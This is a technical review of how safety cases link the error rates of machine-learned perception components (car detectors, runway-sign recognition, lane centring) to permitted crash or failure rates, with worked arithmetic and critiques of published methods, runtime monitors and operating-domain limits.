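The stopped-car result combines several limits, each with its own confidence level, and Salay and colleagues leave calculating the confidence in the combined limit to future work. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020) had already shown one way to do this in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*. In their example, a car brakes for stationary objects on an otherwise empty road, and the target is fewer than one collision per 100,000 km. If objects appear less than once per 100 km, and the car fails to register an object in time on fewer than one in 1,000 approaches, multiplying the two limits gives the target.

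If the limit on objects has a 2% chance of being wrong and the limit on failures has an 8% chance, their product has at most a 10% chance of being wrong, even if the two errors are related. For the stopped car, the chances of error are 1% for the shares of scenes and 0.5% for each of the two miss rates. These add up to 2%, so we could have 98% confidence in the total if each limit were as reliable as stated. That confidence would not cover mistakes in the exposure or in the count of 14 frames, which have no margins for error.

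Vaicenavicius and colleagues put an upper bound on the chance of failure by looking only at the frame in which the detector is least likely to err. The car misses the object altogether only if the detector errs in every frame, including that one, so the bound holds however the errors in successive frames are related. Applying it takes a lot of data. In one of their calculations, a team has to show that the failure rate and the number of objects per kilometre are both below 0.001, when each is really half that. For an 80% chance of showing each, at 90% confidence overall, the team needs 15,922 test samples and about 26,500 km of road data. Vaicenavicius and colleagues consider this practical. It is far more data than 67 frames, but less than a fleet would have to collect to measure its crash rate directly.

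Adding up the chances of error in this way is also an option in Assurance 2.0, where it is called the "sum of doubts". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends the sum of doubts when a rough estimate of confidence is enough, provided the argument's logic has been checked first. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) also treats logical soundness and probability as separate questions. Checking the logic first matters because a calculation with well-supported inputs can still contain a faulty step.

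A later use of ISCaP has such a fault. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) apply the template to YOLOv5x6, a camera-based detector, in the same stopped-car situation. They repeat that the tracker needs nine misses and that a crash takes five more. But they use the limit on the single-frame miss rate in place of the pattern rate. That limit is 0.232 even after they exclude the worst conditions. Multiplying it by the exposure gives 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per frame, or about 18 an hour.

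The correct figure is higher, at about 31 crashes an hour, even though 14 misses sound much less likely than one. A detector that misses 23% of frames would on average miss about 13 of the 55, and the binomial formula gives a 40% chance of at least 14. Salvi and colleagues say that a human expert must review the result before anyone accepts the safety case. A reviewer could find this mistake with a calculator, which is an advantage of arithmetic over an argument in prose.

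### Letting a computer find the dangerous sequences

ISCaP depends on somebody working out which sequences of errors are dangerous. This is manageable for a car braking in a straight line, but harder when each error changes the car's speed and therefore the effect of later errors. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) automate this analysis in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*. They combine the car's control rules with a confusion matrix, a table of how often a classifier gives each label to each kind of object. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. Existing software then calculates the probability that the car meets a formally stated requirement.

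In the paper's example, a car on a road divided into cells must stop beside a pavement if a pedestrian is there, and must not stop otherwise. When a pedestrian is present, the classifier outputs "pedestrian" 10 times in 15, "object" twice and "empty" three times. The car speeds up if the label is "empty" and slows down if it is "pedestrian" or "object". If the car starts at ten cells per step, it has to slow down at every step to stop in time. This requires nine labels other than "empty" followed by a "pedestrian" label, which has a probability of (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 0.09. (The published figure of 0.895 has the decimal point in the wrong place.) With a top speed of one cell per step, only the final label matters, and the same classifier stops the car two times in three.

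The calculation is exact for a very simple model, in which the classifier is as accurate from 50 cells away as from one, nothing on the pavement moves, and each label is independent of the one before. Badithela and colleagues describe the analysis as preliminary.

### Retraining and the residual

Developers retrain perception models often, and ISCaP limits how much of the safety case they must then redo. Its patterns, situations and conditions come from the task of detecting vehicles, so they stay the same when the detector changes. After retraining, the team runs the new detector on the test frames, replaces the single-frame miss rates and recalculates every figure that depends on them. The exposure also stays the same unless the car's driving policy allows for the detector's weaknesses, such as by avoiding busy roads. The team should also check that the binomial formula still fits, because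 a new detector's misses may cluster differently.

The weakest part of the sum is the residual, the term for crashes outside every listed pattern. A list of pre-crash situations from NHTSA, the American road safety agency, covers 99.4% of reported crashes involving light vehicles, and Salay and colleagues suggest basing the residual on the remaining 0.6%. They acknowledge that this assumes data on human drivers' crashes also apply to automated vehicles. A detector might miss a stationary vehicle in clear daylight because its shape is unfamiliar, but human drivers seldom crash for that reason. The 0.6% is also a share of crashes, so one would have to convert it into a rate per frame before adding it to the sum.

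A complete list of situations would not be enough either, because the list of errors within each situation can have gaps. The stopped-car example omits two errors that Salay and colleagues mention themselves: the detector might place the stopped vehicle in the wrong lane, or the car might judge it to be moving. The count of 14 also seems to assume that the tracker is already following the vehicle. If the vehicle first comes into view 35 metres ahead, the tracker has no earlier detections to use. A car that continues at 40 km/h then travels about 13 metres in 12 frames, after which even emergency braking is too late, so 12 misses at the start of the approach would be enough to cause a crash.

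Because Salay and colleagues analyse only one pattern, they leave the residual as an unspecified variable, and their final limit is the residual plus 2.20 × 10⁻⁷. This openly acknowledges the gap in the reasoning, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, but the example therefore sets no limit on the crashes the detector could cause. Engineers can also start from a permitted crash rate and use the equations to solve for the miss rate that the detector must achieve. They would have to reserve part of the risk budget for the residual before dividing the rest among the patterns.

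## Starting from a permitted failure rate

Aircraft engineers routinely work down from a permitted failure rate. They judge how serious a failure would be, look up how often regulators allow a failure that serious, and divide the permitted rate among the parts that could cause it. Some safety researchers want to treat a machine-learned component like any other part and compute its test targets from its share of the rate. A developer could then explain why a detector must find 90% of signs rather than 80% or 99%, which nobody could do for the 93% figure in the SMIRK safety case.

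### Dividing the rate with a fault tree

The starting number in aviation is a *quantitative safety objective*, an upper limit on the average probability of a failure. The limit is lower for failures with worse effects. Under American guidance for small aircraft, a failure that slightly reduces safety margins or slightly increases the crew's workload is "minor" and may happen up to once in 1,000 flight hours (10⁻³ per hour).

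Engineers divide the limit among components using a *fault tree*. The hazard is at the top, with its possible causes below it, down to basic events such as a dead sensor. Causes that are each enough on their own join under an OR gate, and their probabilities, when small, roughly add up. Causes that must all occur together join under an AND gate, and their probabilities multiply if they are independent. Two parts under an OR gate could each receive half of a limit of 10⁻³. Under an AND gate, each could fail about three times in 100, but not if they fail for the same reason, as two cameras facing the same low sun might.

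The fault tree does not determine how to split the permitted failure rate among the parts. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) recommends trying different splits, and retraining or replacing components, until the total risk is tolerable and each part can achieve its share. Fault trees traditionally leave out software mistakes, but engineers can include a learned model because, unlike conventional software, it has an error rate for a given mix of inputs.

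### A runway sign in twelve images

Ganesh Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center carries out the whole calculation for an aircraft in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. As the aircraft taxis, a camera films the ground ahead and a neural network checks each image for No Entry signs. If the network detects a sign in enough of the last 12 images, further code confirms the sign and the system warns the crew.

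The number 12 comes from the time available. At the top taxiing speed of 15.43 metres per second (30 knots), a pilot who takes three seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 66 metres to stop. The system has to detect signs from 85 metres away, which leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, enough for 12 images at about ten a second.

Pai classes a missing warning as minor because the pilot is also watching for signs and the system is only a backup. The limit for the whole system is therefore 10⁻³ per flight hour. Pai keeps the share that an earlier fault tree for the same system gave to missed signs, 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. He assumes that an aircraft passes two such signs per flight, so he halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴. He calls the result a limit per flight, but the halving makes sense only if it is a limit per sign, which is one missed sign in 5,000.

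The next step is to choose how many detections confirm a sign. If six are enough, the system misses a sign when the network fails in seven or more of the 12 images. Let *p* be the chance that the network misses the sign in one image. If the images are independent, the chance of missing the sign altogether is

Σ C(12, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(12 − *k*), for *k* from 7 to 12.

This reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is 0.124. To leave a margin, Pai requires the network to miss the sign in at most 10% of images. At 10%, the formula gives 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit. The earlier design confirmed a sign after five detections and let the network miss the sign in 19% of images. By the same formula, that design would miss about four signs in 10,000, twice the limit.

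Other thresholds would also work. Requiring seven detections lowers the permitted miss rate to about 8%, and requiring five raises it to about 17%. Requiring five would therefore allow a worse network, but it would also make false warnings more likely. Pai's calculation leaves out false detections, so it cannot show which threshold is best, and Pai acknowledges that the omission makes the requirements too optimistic.

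Pai adds a "tolerable miss ratio", the share of the 12 images in which the network may miss the sign. He sets it one standard deviation above the average:

(1.2 + 1.04) / 12 = 0.187

This ratio allows two misses in 12, although the confirmation rule allows six. A network that misses exactly 10% of images, as the other requirement allows, would miss three or more on about one approach in nine. The ratio could be a useful warning sign in testing, but as a strict limit it would rule out a network that meets the safety objective.

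### What the independence assumption hides

The calculation assumes that the camera works, that no data are lost or altered on the way to the crew, and that nothing on the airfield resembles a No Entry sign. Engineers can check these conditions or guard against violations. The calculation also assumes that images are independent. This is harder to defend, and Pai says it is false because successive images show nearly the same scene.

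He answers that he assumes independence only to write the requirements, and that anyone who verifies the system must use realistic sequences. He also argues that random errors are a middle case between a network that is always right and one that is always wrong, and that a network that meets the requirements will therefore meet the safety objective.

That last step fails for the requirements on single images. Suppose a network recognises 90% of signs in every image and the other 10% in none, perhaps because their paint has faded. It misses 10% of images, which the requirements allow, but it also misses 10% of signs, 500 times the limit. Even if the network were otherwise perfect, one unrecognisable sign in 5,000 would be enough to reach the limit.

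Testing this network directly against Pai's first requirement, that the system miss fewer than 2 signs in 10,000, would show that it fails. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the requirement takes about 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign, or about 24,000 if one miss is allowed. The test for single images is hardly smaller. Pai calculates that at least 26,393 independent samples are needed to be 99.9% sure that the measured miss rate is within 1.2 percentage points of the true one. Twelve images from one approach are not independent, so this test also needs tens of thousands of approaches. His formula works for any distribution and is pessimistic; a normal approximation would reduce the number of samples to about 6,800. The 10% figure is useful to the people training the network, but only the test of whole approaches supports a safety claim.

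### What aviation regulators ask for

Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, broadly supports this approach. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, it asks developers for performance measures that give a conservative estimate of how often each kind of failure will occur. It says they should add a margin for the difference between a model's performance in training and in use, and then work out how later processing changes the failure rate. EASA also tells them to look for conditions in which errors concentrate, and to check that supposedly independent parts do not make the same errors.

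A footnote in the same paper calls relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis "challenging" and says it needs more research. EASA initially planned to accept only applications in which no machine-learning component needs either of the two highest grades of development rigour. Those grades apply where a failure would have the worst consequences, so the warning system for taxiing pilots is much closer to what a regulator might approve than a system that lands the aircraft.

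Developers still have no finished standard. EASA proposed draft detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and released a draft third issue of its concept paper in June 2026 (EASA, 2026). The new issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and to operations with no human user present. EASA took comments on it until 12 August.

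The industry's own standard is late. EUROCAE and SAE International, which write technical standards for aircraft equipment, are preparing it jointly as ED-324 and ARP6983. In August 2025 they aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and gives June 2027 for the supporting information and use cases. Parts of Pai's method have already informed the committee's work.

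### Keeping a car in its lane

The same approach becomes much harder when the permitted rate is very low. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a car that keeps itself centred in an American motorway lane at 31 metres per second. Three of the six researchers also helped to write AMLAS, and the team wants to supply the numbers that AMLAS leaves to the developer.

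The car may leave its safe area at most 10⁻⁸ times per hour, or once in 100 million hours. Shahbeigi and colleagues use published failure rates for the parts of automated vehicles to allocate 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour of this limit to perception. Perception fails if its estimate of the car's position in the lane is wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive images. Elsewhere they equate 94 images with 0.94 seconds, which implies that the camera takes 100 images a second. The car travels about 44 metres in the time the camera takes 143 images.

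Their wording for requirements improves on a bare detection rate because each requirement must specify the conditions, the measure, its limit, the number of consecutive inputs, the permitted probability of failure and the confidence in it. They leave the confidence for later work. They also want the model to meet its requirements in each part of the operating domain, for instance first in sunshine and then also in rain, until the parts cover every condition that matters to the model.

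The first problem is the conversion from hours to images. Shahbeigi and colleagues require the chance of failure over 143 images to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, but do not explain how they derive this from the permitted rate of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. An hour contains about 2,500 separate stretches of 143 images. If each had a 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ chance of failure, perception would fail 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, about 320 times the permitted rate.

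They then assume that errors tend to persist, so the chance of an error grows by a factor of 1.05 from one image to the next. From this they calculate that the detector may err in at most 2.7% of images, an accuracy of at least 0.973. One can reproduce the figure by multiplying 0.027 by 0.027 × 1.05, then by 0.027 × 1.05², and so on for 143 images. But after about 75 images these factors, which are meant to be probabilities, exceed 1, and the last is about 28. If they are capped at 1, the same model permits errors in 24% of images.

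This mistake happens to make the requirement stricter. The answer's dependence on the assumed persistence matters more. The table shows the highest error rate that keeps the chance of 143 consecutive errors below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

| Assumption about successive images | Permitted error rate per image |
|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 86% |
| The chance of error grows 5% per image, up to certainty | 24% |
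| The same, with no upper limit (the published calculation) | 2.7% |
| After an error, the next image is wrong 90% of the time | 0.19% |
| After an error, the next image is wrong 95% of the time | 0.00009% |

Shahbeigi and colleagues cite no measurement for the factor of 1.05. They exclude errors that a particular input triggers every time, arguing that these cannot be handled with probabilities and that developers must eliminate them. That is a reasonable instruction to developers, but a worn stretch of road could cause this kind of error for 44 metres, and a safety case cannot assume that developers have found every such stretch.

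### From 0.973 to 0.889

Shahbeigi and colleagues calculate that accuracy must be at least 0.973, but they adopt a requirement of 0.889. This permits errors in 11.1% of images, about four times the 2.7% that their calculation allows. They say they balanced the calculated figure against "architectural mitigations and offline validation results", but they give no validation results and do not say how many errors the mitigations would correct.

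To make up the difference, the rest of the car would have to correct about three errors in four, including the persistent ones. The tracker might correct some of them, since it can estimate the lane from earlier images for up to 0.94 seconds. It would help when the detector finds no marking, but it may do little when the detector reports a marking in the wrong place. The lower requirement might still be safe, because the corrected calculation permits even more errors. But a reader cannot derive 0.889 from the permitted failure rate, and the exercise was meant to make that possible.

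The next two requirements are a *recall* above 0.910, meaning that the detector finds more than 91% of the markings that are there, and a *precision* above 0.995, meaning that more than 99.5% of the markings it reports are real. Shahbeigi and colleagues derive both from the 2.7% limit on errors and a second limit, which allows the detector to report no marking, rightly or wrongly, in at most 79.8% of images. The first limit treats errors as persistent, but the second treats them as independent, because 0.798⁹⁴ is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

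Meeting the two requirements also does not guarantee the 2.7% limit. On a motorway where every image contains markings, a detector with a recall of 0.910 and a precision of 0.995 errs in about 9.4% of images. It would stay within 2.7% only if fewer than about three images in ten contained markings. The stop-sign requirements had the same problem.

The last requirement concerns where the detector places the markings. Perception must not be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 images. Shahbeigi and colleagues translate this into a mean squared error below "0.66 m", but squared error is measured in square metres, so this limit allows a typical error of up to √0.66, or about 0.81 metres. A detector that was wrong by 0.8 metres in every image would pass, despite always exceeding the original 0.66-metre limit.

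Correcting the units would not be enough, because limiting the average error does not limit the largest error. A detector that is exact in 95% of images and wrong by 2.5 metres in the other 5% would have a mean squared error of only 0.31. If the errors came in consecutive images, the car could steer into the next lane, since a centred car has 0.95 metres to spare on each side. A better requirement would limit how often the error exceeds 0.66 metres and for how many images in a row.

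### Weighting errors by how often the inputs occur

Dong and colleagues focus on measuring a component's failure rate to compare it with the share allotted to it in the fault tree. Their main example is an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and cables. If its camera software misclassifies an object, the navigation software may plan a bad route and bring the vehicle too close to the equipment. They draw a fault tree for this hazard but set no limit on how often it may occur. They would base the limit on how well human divers and remote operators do the same work, and they urge the industry to collect data on this, since very little exists.

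Their measure is the probability that the model misclassifies the next input it meets in use. They divide all possible inputs into small cells and calculate

failure probability = Σ (chance that an input falls in cell *i* × error rate within cell *i*).

This is the earlier calculation for a detector used by day and by night, repeated for thousands of much narrower conditions. Each cell must be small enough that all inputs in it have the same correct label. Dong and colleagues estimate the first factor from a sample of operating data. For the second, they generate random variations of the inputs in each cell and count how many the model gets wrong. A model therefore scores badly if it labels a photograph correctly but mislabels slightly altered copies, a weakness that an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal.

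They first tried the method on artificial data sets in which each input is a point in a square.

| Data set | Error on test data | Average over cells | Average weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the main example, weighting raises the estimate because the model makes most of its errors where inputs are most common. But all three weighted estimates are below the test error, and for the sparse data the difference is nearly tenfold. Dong and colleagues assume that their data represent actual use. If so, the test error is a fair estimate of the failure probability, and the new method underestimates it.

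The reason is probably how the method treats cells that contain no data. Nobody has labelled an input there, so Dong and colleagues assume that the label the model gives most often is correct. If the model is wrong throughout such a cell, the method still counts it as right. Sparse data leave more cells empty, which fits the pattern in the table. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the model's own label is a strong assumption, and they suggest paying people to label more cells.

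The stated uncertainty also needs checking. In the main example, the estimate is 0.4891% and the 97.5% upper limit is 0.4899%. The paper's formula puts the limit 1.96 standard deviations above the estimate, which would be 0.88% with the printed variance. Either the printed variances are standard deviations, or the limits are much too close to the estimates.

The space of possible photographs has far too many cells to test them all, so for the underwater vehicle Dong and colleagues compressed each image to eight numbers, used the compressed form to estimate how common different images were, and tested a random sample of cells. The vehicle existed only in a simulator, where it had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its own docking cage. The detector was YOLOv3, which is now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

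Dong and colleagues compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which developers alter the training images to confuse the model. Adversarial training lowered the detector's mean average precision on test images from 0.92 to 0.85, but also lowered the estimated failure probability. On a real wheeled robot that had to recognise five traffic signs, adversarial training reduced the precision from 0.99 to 0.80, and they concluded that a loss this large can make a detector less reliable overall. Neither a test score nor a robustness score would have been enough to choose between the detectors.

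In a medical example, they assessed a model that helps doctors decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. The model has only 11 input variables, so they could check their estimate against one from directly sampling 100,000 inputs, and the two matched. This suggests that the arithmetic works when there are few variables, but it is weaker evidence for camera images, where the compression and the labelling of empty cells matter more.

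### From an hour to an image

To turn a rate per hour into a rate per image, engineers need to know how often the relevant situation arises and how errors in successive images are related. The table compares the three methods with the linking argument for the stopped car.

| Method | How often the situation arises | How successive errors are related |
|---|---|---|
| Pai, runway signs | Two signs per flight | Independent over 12 images |
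| Shahbeigi and colleagues, lane centring | Not stated | Persistent in one limit, independent in another |
| Dong and colleagues, underwater objects | Not stated | One image counts per object |
| Salay and colleagues, stopped car | One stopped car every 500 metres | Independent over 55 images |

The first quantity is fairly easy to obtain, since an airline can count signs and a survey company can count pipes. Dong and colleagues largely avoid the second by counting only the image in which an object first becomes large enough to recognise. Different objects are more plausibly independent than successive images of one object. If a vehicle met 20 objects an hour and misclassified 1% of them, it would make one error every five hours on average. However, this estimate covers only the first classification of each object. The safety case also needs separate arguments that the vehicle locates each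 object correctly, recognises it in time and keeps track of it, which Dong and colleagues leave for future work.

Developers who rely on successive images could measure how long errors last by running the detector on continuous recordings, but none of these methods includes this step. For the runway signs, testing whole approaches would reveal a wrong assumption, because one missed sign in 5,000 is frequent enough to observe. For lane centring, the limit of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ failures per hour is far too low to test by driving, so the safety case would depend on the assumption being right.

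## Relying on monitors, backups and operating limits

Test driving cannot confirm a failure rate as low as a few in a billion hours, so some safety engineers conclude that a safety case should not require a learned component to meet such a rate. They would rely instead on simpler parts around the component, such as a monitor that checks it or a backup that takes over, and on limits to where and how fast the system operates.

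Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue for trusting the learned parts as little as possible and guarding them with simpler ones. Nuclear plants already work roughly this way. The control system may be complicated, but the protection system only has to detect a dangerous condition and shut the reactor down. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby criticize the shift of attention from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI".

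IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, lets designers treat a learned component as unrelated to safety if they show that a monitor is sufficiently independent of it, according to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020). The monitor must then reach the integrity level that the component would have needed. If the component is a detector, its miss rate would no longer be part of the safety argument, and engineers would have to link the monitor's performance to the crash rate instead.

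### What the safety case claims

The templates by Bloomfield and colleagues include one for a learned sensor with a monitor. Its top claim is that the whole arrangement has some safety property, and it rests on four further claims:

- The sensor performs as its own part of the safety case states.
- The monitor's guards detect when the system is about to leave a permitted range of conditions or behaviour.
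- A recovery action then brings the system back into that range.
- The sensor, guards and recovery action together secure the safety property.

Bloomfield and colleagues consider the last claim the important one, because each part could work as described and still leave a gap between them.

Bloomfield and colleagues describe three types of guard. An environment guard checks the surroundings, as when a photocell detects that it is too dark to fly a drone. A health guard checks the model, for example by altering the input slightly and seeing whether the output changes. A behaviour guard compares inputs and outputs with fixed bounds. They keep machine learning out of the guards, which need higher assurance than the sensor, and use conventional software for the recovery action.

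All this assumes that engineers can define a range that is both safe and useful. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that this may be impossible for complex behaviour, and that a guard may not detect an unstable output that stays within its bounds. For example, a detector's output can be within the normal range even when it places a pedestrian on the pavement who is actually in the road.

The recovery action also has to suit the failure. The monitor in SMIRK responded to a suspicious image by not braking, so it increased the number of missed pedestrians. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that a vehicle that loses all its sensors could slow down and stop. That may work in a car park, but an aircraft about to land needs a different recovery action.

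### Tighter limits after a failure

SACE calls a temporary set of tighter limits a *reduced operating domain*. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a passenger shuttle whose long-range object sensors fail. The shuttle lowers its maximum speed and takes its passengers to a safe place using only its short-range sensors.

As an illustration, suppose a shuttle takes one second to react and brakes at 2 m/s². It needs 48 metres to stop from 12 m/s, but only 15 metres from 6 m/s. If some of its sensors fail and the rest are reliable only up to 15 metres, the shuttle must stay at or below 6 m/s, or about 22 km/h.

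The argument now depends largely on braking distance, which engineers can measure. It still requires the short-range sensors to work and the shuttle to detect that the long-range ones have failed. Detecting a failure is easy if a sensor stops sending data, but much harder if the sensor works and the software misses a car.

Designers can also restrict what the system does. At emergency roadworks, a self-driving car might slow down, hand everything except lane keeping to the driver, or both. In another of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, an insulin pump that loses its connection to the patient's records is not allowed to change the infusion rate until the connection returns or a health professional intervenes. This prevents changes based on incomplete information, but a constant rate could become dangerous if the patient's blood sugar is falling, so the safety case would have to show that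 somebody will intervene in time.

The system also has to detect when it is leaving its normal operating domain, and it can often do this with a simple measurement. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that may drive only in rain up to a certain intensity. The car treats its wipers switching to rapid mode as the sign that it has reached the limit. The wipers switch below the permitted maximum, which leaves a margin. Other boundaries are harder to detect, such as the point where sleet becomes snow.

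### When one cause defeats both parts

A monitor can greatly improve safety if it fails independently of the component. If the component fails once in 1,000 demands and the monitor independently misses one in 1,000 of those failures, the pair fails once in a million demands. But if a tenth of the component's failures have causes that also make the monitor miss them, the pair fails about once in 10,000 demands.

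In general, let *p* be the component's failure rate, *c* the share of its failures that also defeat the monitor, and *m* the monitor's miss rate for the other failures. The failure rate of the pair is then

*p* × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*].

The table uses the same figures for *p* and *m* throughout.

| Share of component failures that also defeat the monitor | Failure rate of the pair |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
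| 0.1% | about 1 in 500,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 9,900 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 |

Once shared causes account for 10% of failures, improving the monitor's performance on the other failures barely lowers the pair's failure rate. Even if the monitor caught all the others, the pair would still fail once in 10,000.

Testing whether a monitor and the component it checks fail from shared causes requires many component failures. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than one failure in 1,000, a team needs about 3,000 component failures, and the monitor must catch all of them. If the component fails once per 1,000 demands, collecting that many failures takes about three million demands. The team could inject artificial failures, but these may not have the causes that would also make the monitor fail.

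Bloomfield and colleagues give an example of two cameras whose detectors each find 85% of vehicles. They put the chance that both miss a vehicle at 2% (0.15 × 0.15), which assumes that the misses are independent. If the detectors missed the same vehicles, the figure would be 15%. Bloomfield and colleagues ask for test evidence of independence, or at least a limit on the dependence. They suggest that rain may be less of a problem than gaps in the training data, because it tends to produce inconsistent errors that the system can notice. An object missing from the training data may cause every detector to fail in the same way.

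### Estimating uncertainty while the system runs

Some monitors estimate how likely the model is to be wrong about its current input. A network's own confidence score is a poor guide, because networks often assign high scores to wrong answers. Another method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the network several times on the same input with different parts switched off at random. If the answers vary widely, the system treats the result as uncertain.

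Developers can also train a network to output a confidence value *c* along with its prediction *P*. During training, they score the blend *cP* + (1 − *c*)*T*, where *T* is the correct answer. A low *c* moves the blend towards the correct answer but incurs a penalty, so the network learns to output a low *c* mainly when its prediction is likely to be wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that *c* is not a probability. Developers have to find a safe threshold for *c* by testing, and find a new one whenever the model changes.

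Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, combine such warnings with test results in a single calculation. Their example is a component that recognises stop signs on German roads. The chance that it misses a sign without warning the rest of the car must be at most 0.002. They calculate an upper limit on that chance as

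*t* × (1 − *s* − *d*) + *s* × (1 − *g*),

where *t* is an upper limit on the miss rate from testing, *s* is the share of use outside the intended conditions, *d* is the share of misses that trigger a warning, and *g* is the share of out-of-scope use that the car detects. They assume that the component always fails outside its intended conditions.

To estimate *d*, they suppose that a test on 100,000 images produces about 200 misses and that the component warns of 85 of them. That is 42.5% of the misses, but they require 99.99% confidence, so they use only 30%. The next table shows how each consideration changes the highest value of *t* that still meets the target.

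| Evidence included so far | Highest permitted *t* |
|---|---|
| Testing alone | 0.0020 |
| 0.05% of use outside the intended conditions | 0.0015 |
| Warnings for 30% of misses | 0.0021 |
| A GPS check that detects about half of out-of-scope use | 0.0025 |
| Wrong labels on 0.1% of test images | 0.0015 |

The harm from the wrong labels outweighs the benefit of the warnings, which is a good reason to include both in the same calculation. Kläs and colleagues make the worst-case assumption that every wrong label hides a miss.

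Their method doesn't need the monitor and the model to be independent, because they measure *d* on the model's own misses. A cause that defeats both will lower *d*, provided that it appears in the test data. But 200 misses cannot justify much trust in a monitor. Even if the component had warned of all 200, the credit at 99.99% confidence would be only about 95.5%, far short of the 99.9% in the arithmetic above. (A component that warned on every image would satisfy the equation however bad it was, since the equation leaves out the cost of needless stops.)

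The 0.05% for out-of-scope use takes up a quarter of the target and is partly expert judgement. It is hard to see how anyone could hold such a judgement with 99.99% confidence. Kläs and colleagues are more cautious about general detectors of unfamiliar inputs. They recommend using these detectors but giving them no numerical credit, because nobody can collect a representative sample of everything outside the intended conditions.

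### The valet-parking study

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) proposes that a car recalculate confidence in its safety case as conditions change. Its example is a car that parks itself after the driver leaves it at a handover point. The car must not hit a pedestrian while moving, and it brakes when its object detector finds an obstacle within a critical distance.

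One method starts with a hazard, such as a collision with a pedestrian hidden by another object, and uses a fault tree to show the events that could lead to it. It lists the relevant conditions for each event, such as fog, lighting and speed. It then converts the fault tree into a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables leading to it. The network can represent shared causes, such as speed, which can affect both detection and braking.

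The network also has variables for the completeness of the data, the model's uncertainty as measured by Monte Carlo dropout, and the adequacy of testing. Experts supply the initial probabilities, which developers can revise using simulation results. As the car drives, it feeds the current conditions into the network, which calculates a new confidence score.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance built this in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a camera, a laser scanner and a script that changed the weather. The system produced confidence scores during the simulation. They call it a proof of concept and report no detection accuracy, collision rate or comparison of the scores with what happened. The study therefore shows that a car can calculate such a score while driving, but not that a low score predicts danger.

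The measure of data completeness is the share of samples that show relevant scenarios, so thousands of near-identical images of one scenario would score highly. The operating limits were learned from simulation using decision trees, and the printed rules contradict each other. Under the same lighting and fog conditions, one rule excludes speeds above about 44 km/h, while another allows speeds above about 57 km/h if there is little rain. In heavier rain at those higher speeds, the rules allow driving when visibility is below about 2,600 metres and forbid it when visibility is better. An engineer would have to check such limits before a monitor could use them.

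### Monitors that need perception themselves

A reactor's protection system can measure pressure with a gauge, but a car's monitor may need to detect a pedestrian that the main detector has missed, which is the task developers used machine learning for. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) say in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to neural networks.

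Bloomfield and Rushby largely accept this objection. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), they point out that an autonomous vehicle acts on a model of the world built by learned perception, and they think nobody can assure its accuracy. They concede that guards often need learned perception too. In response, they propose diverse components, several layers of defence and very small operating domains.

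Using different sensors is one way to obtain diversity. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a test with a Volkswagen ID.3 that had one learned model for its camera and another for its laser scanner. The camera model classified a poster as a truck, but the laser model didn't classify it as a vehicle. When the poster came within a calculated safety zone, the monitor flagged the disagreement. The test demonstrates the idea well, but one poster is not enough to estimate a failure rate. Comparing the models also cannot reveal an object that both miss.

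Another reply is to give the monitor a narrower task. The monitor in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) only has to predict whether a detector has missed a person. It uses a separate, broadly trained model as well as signals from the detector, so it can catch some failures in which those signals look normal. *TRIM* (2026) monitors a laser-based detector's internal activity over time for signs of missed objects. On nuScenes, a set of driving recordings, it distinguished failures better than an otherwise matching monitor that used single frames. However, a monitor that relies on the detector's internal activity may miss the same things the detector does.

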